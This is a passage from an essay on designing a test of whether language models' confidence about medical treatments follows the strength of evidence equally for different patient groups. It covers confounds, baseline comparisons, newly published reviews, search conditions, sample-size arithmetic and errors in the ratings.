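The sentence about religion shows how much a model's confidence changes when an irrelevant detail is added to a patient's description. In Testoni and Calixto's results, the size of that change seems to depend on the model. A sentence about orientation or religion lowered average confidence by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points in GPT-5.1 and by 2.0 to 5.5 points in OpenBioLLM-70B. A five-point gap between two groups of patients would therefore be unusually large for GPT-5.1, but for OpenBioLLM-70B it could be an ordinary reaction to an extra sentence.

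Confidence may also follow the amount of text about a treatment. The tester can check this by counting the papers that mention both the treatment and the group, then adding that count to the regression. If b then falls close to zero, the ratings explain little beyond what the amount of text explains. The most useful topics have a lot of text but weak evidence, or little text but strong evidence.

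To check whether the ratings can be guessed from the wording of the questions, the tester can train a simple text-only classifier on questions from some topics and have it predict the ratings for others. The wording of HealthFC's claims seems to reveal little about their verdicts. A language model that Vladika and colleagues trained on the claims alone reached an F1 of 0.39 for the verdicts, compared with 0.68 for the best system that also had the articles. If a classifier did well on the proposed questions, the tester would have to reword them or change the mix of topics.

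The results also need to be compared with those of programs that ignore the evidence, such as one that is always firm and one that always hedges. In MedREQAL, 74% of the correct labels are "not enough information", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all six models that Vladika and colleagues tested. The best model, Mixtral, scored 62%, and GPT-4 scored 41%, largely because it classed two thirds of the claims as supported. Each group needs its own comparison. If nine in ten ratings for pregnant women are low, a model that hedges whenever a prompt contains the word "pregnant" will appear right nine times out of ten.

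### New reviews, with and without search

A model trained on a review may repeat the review's rating without assessing the evidence. Gumus reduced this risk by using 50 Cochrane reviews first published between July and October 2026, after the stated training cut-offs of the main commercial models.

A new review can repeat the conclusion of an earlier version, as happened for 18 of the 65 questions. All four models scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on these 18 than on the 31 questions with no earlier version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 11 questions on which the conclusion had changed could be especially useful, because a model that relied on memory would tend to give the old answer. For the proposed test, the tester would look for reviews in which the certainty had changed for one group but not the other.

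Each model should then answer under three conditions:

- without search, which shows what it learned in training
- with search but with the review hidden, which shows whether it can judge the underlying studies
- with unrestricted search, which is closest to what many users get

Gumus tested the two conditions on models that could search for papers. To hide a review, the program blocked the review's identifiers and the whole Cochrane database, and returned only papers published before the reviewers' own search. When the review was hidden, the models' average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57.

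Much of that drop came from the message limit rather than from how the models judged evidence. In 43 of the 160 runs with the review hidden, the model reached its 40-message limit without answering. When Gumus doubled the limit for the questions that had caused trouble, two of three models gained almost 0.3. A tester who set the limit too low might conclude that models handle thinly studied groups badly when they had only run out of messages while looking for trials.

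The kind of mistake may also depend on whether the model can find the review. With unrestricted search, most of the wording errors were claims stated too firmly. With the review hidden, 10 of the 17 failed answers that Gumus had a model examine closely rated the certainty too low, and only 2 overclaimed. Those 17 were mostly among the worst answers, so the proportions don't apply to all the failed answers. But a model could plausibly overstate the evidence for a group when it finds a review and understate it when it doesn't.

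### How many questions would it take?

The hardest quantity to estimate is d, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose each of two groups has 50 questions with strong evidence and 50 with weak evidence, and confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points within each of these four sets.

The average for each cell then has a variance of 15² ÷ 50, or 4.5. Because d combines all four averages, its variance is 4 × 4.5, or 18, and its standard error is √18, or about 4.2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about ±8 points.

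That is enough to detect a model whose confidence does not change with the strength of the evidence for pregnant women, where d is −30. It would not reliably detect a model whose confidence rose by 30 points for other adults and 25 for pregnant women. A margin of ±4 points requires 4 × 15² × (1.96 ÷ 4)², or about 216, questions per cell, for a total of 864.

A constant shift is easier to measure because the estimate uses all the questions about each group. With 50 questions per cell, the margin of error for the average gap between the groups is already about ±4 points.

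The formula assumes that every answer is independent. Matching the groups, so that both have the same rating in each topic, can narrow the margin. If a model's answers for the two matched groups have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for d with 50 questions per cell falls from about ±8 to ±6. Asking one question in five different ways narrows the margin much less than asking about five topics.

The main limit on the test will be the number of strong ratings. Only 7% of Cochrane ratings are high, so a tester would have to go through about 3,100 ratings per group to find 216 high ones. The share could be lower for a group with thinner evidence, and at 2% the tester would have to go through 10,800. Counting moderate ratings as strong too would raise the share to 31% and reduce the number to about 700, but the contrast between strong and weak evidence would be smaller.

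Running the models takes little time by comparison. Gumus's 780 runs with unrestricted search took about 26 hours on one laptop, or two minutes each. At that speed, one answer to each of the 864 questions would take about 29 hours.

### What if the ratings are wrong?

Experts often disagree about ratings, and rating mistakes make a model look less responsive to evidence than it is. Suppose a model states 90% confidence when the evidence is strong and 60% when it is weak, but a fifth of the questions under each label belong under the other. The average would be 84% for questions labelled strong and 66% for those labelled weak, so the measured rise would be 18 points instead of 30.

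If raters made more mistakes about one group, the test could show a difference between groups that does not exist. If one rating in ten were wrong for other adults and one in five for pregnant women, the measured rises would be 24 and 18 points. The tester would report that the model's confidence followed the evidence less closely for pregnant women, even though the model had treated both groups alike. Such an imbalance is quite likely, because raters have to use more judgement where there are few trials.

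The tester should therefore report how often raters agreed about each group, not just overall, and use ratings at least two levels apart where possible. The EarlyDx researchers used another safeguard. Four clinicians checked the language model's judgements on 1,000 visits, and at least three of them agreed with it in 76% of cases. Li and colleagues then scored five models again using only the diagnoses that at least three clinicians had confirmed, and the models ranked in the same order as before. A result about patient groups would be much more convincing if it also held after this kind of check.

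### Small groups and empty cells

A tester who tries to cover every group will have too few questions for each. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester runs ten independent tests, one per group, at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one apparent difference is about 40% even when the model treats all ten groups equally. The tester would do better to choose two or three groups in advance, report the margin of error for each, and treat any difference found in other groups as a lead for another study.

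For some groups, one of the four cells may be almost empty. For example, strong evidence about medicines in pregnancy mostly concerns pregnancy and childbirth themselves, so most of it has no counterpart in other adults. The tester could compare low certainty with very low certainty instead, but experts often disagree about a difference of one level. Without a usable contrast, the study can still measure the shift c where the evidence is weak for both groups. It can't estimate d, and the tester should not report the missing estimate as a finding of equal treatment.

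An experiment with invented trials could fill the gap. The tester would describe a patient and a new drug with a made-up name, then give the model a report of one trial of the drug, conducted entirely in people like the patient. The trial would have 20,000 participants in some prompts and 200 in others. The proportional reduction in risk would be the same in both, but the confidence interval would be wider for the smaller trial. The patient and the participants would be pregnant in a third of the prompts, over 80 in another third, and aged 45 to 65 in the rest.

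The larger trial would then provide equally strong evidence for every group, and the smaller trial equally weak evidence. The amount of text about the drug could not explain any difference between groups, because no text about it would exist outside the prompt. If a model treated the groups alike, the larger trial would raise its confidence by about the same amount for each.

The experiment would test only how a model uses evidence it is given. A model might also accept any trial report, as several did when the "treatment" was a bowling ball, or doubt that anyone had enrolled 20,000 pregnant women. The invented trials would work best alongside the real topics. If a model's confidence changed with the size of the invented trials in pregnant women but not with the strength of the evidence on real medicines, the likely problem would be that it did not know or could not find the research on pregnancy.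 If its confidence did not change in either case, giving it more research to read would probably not help.
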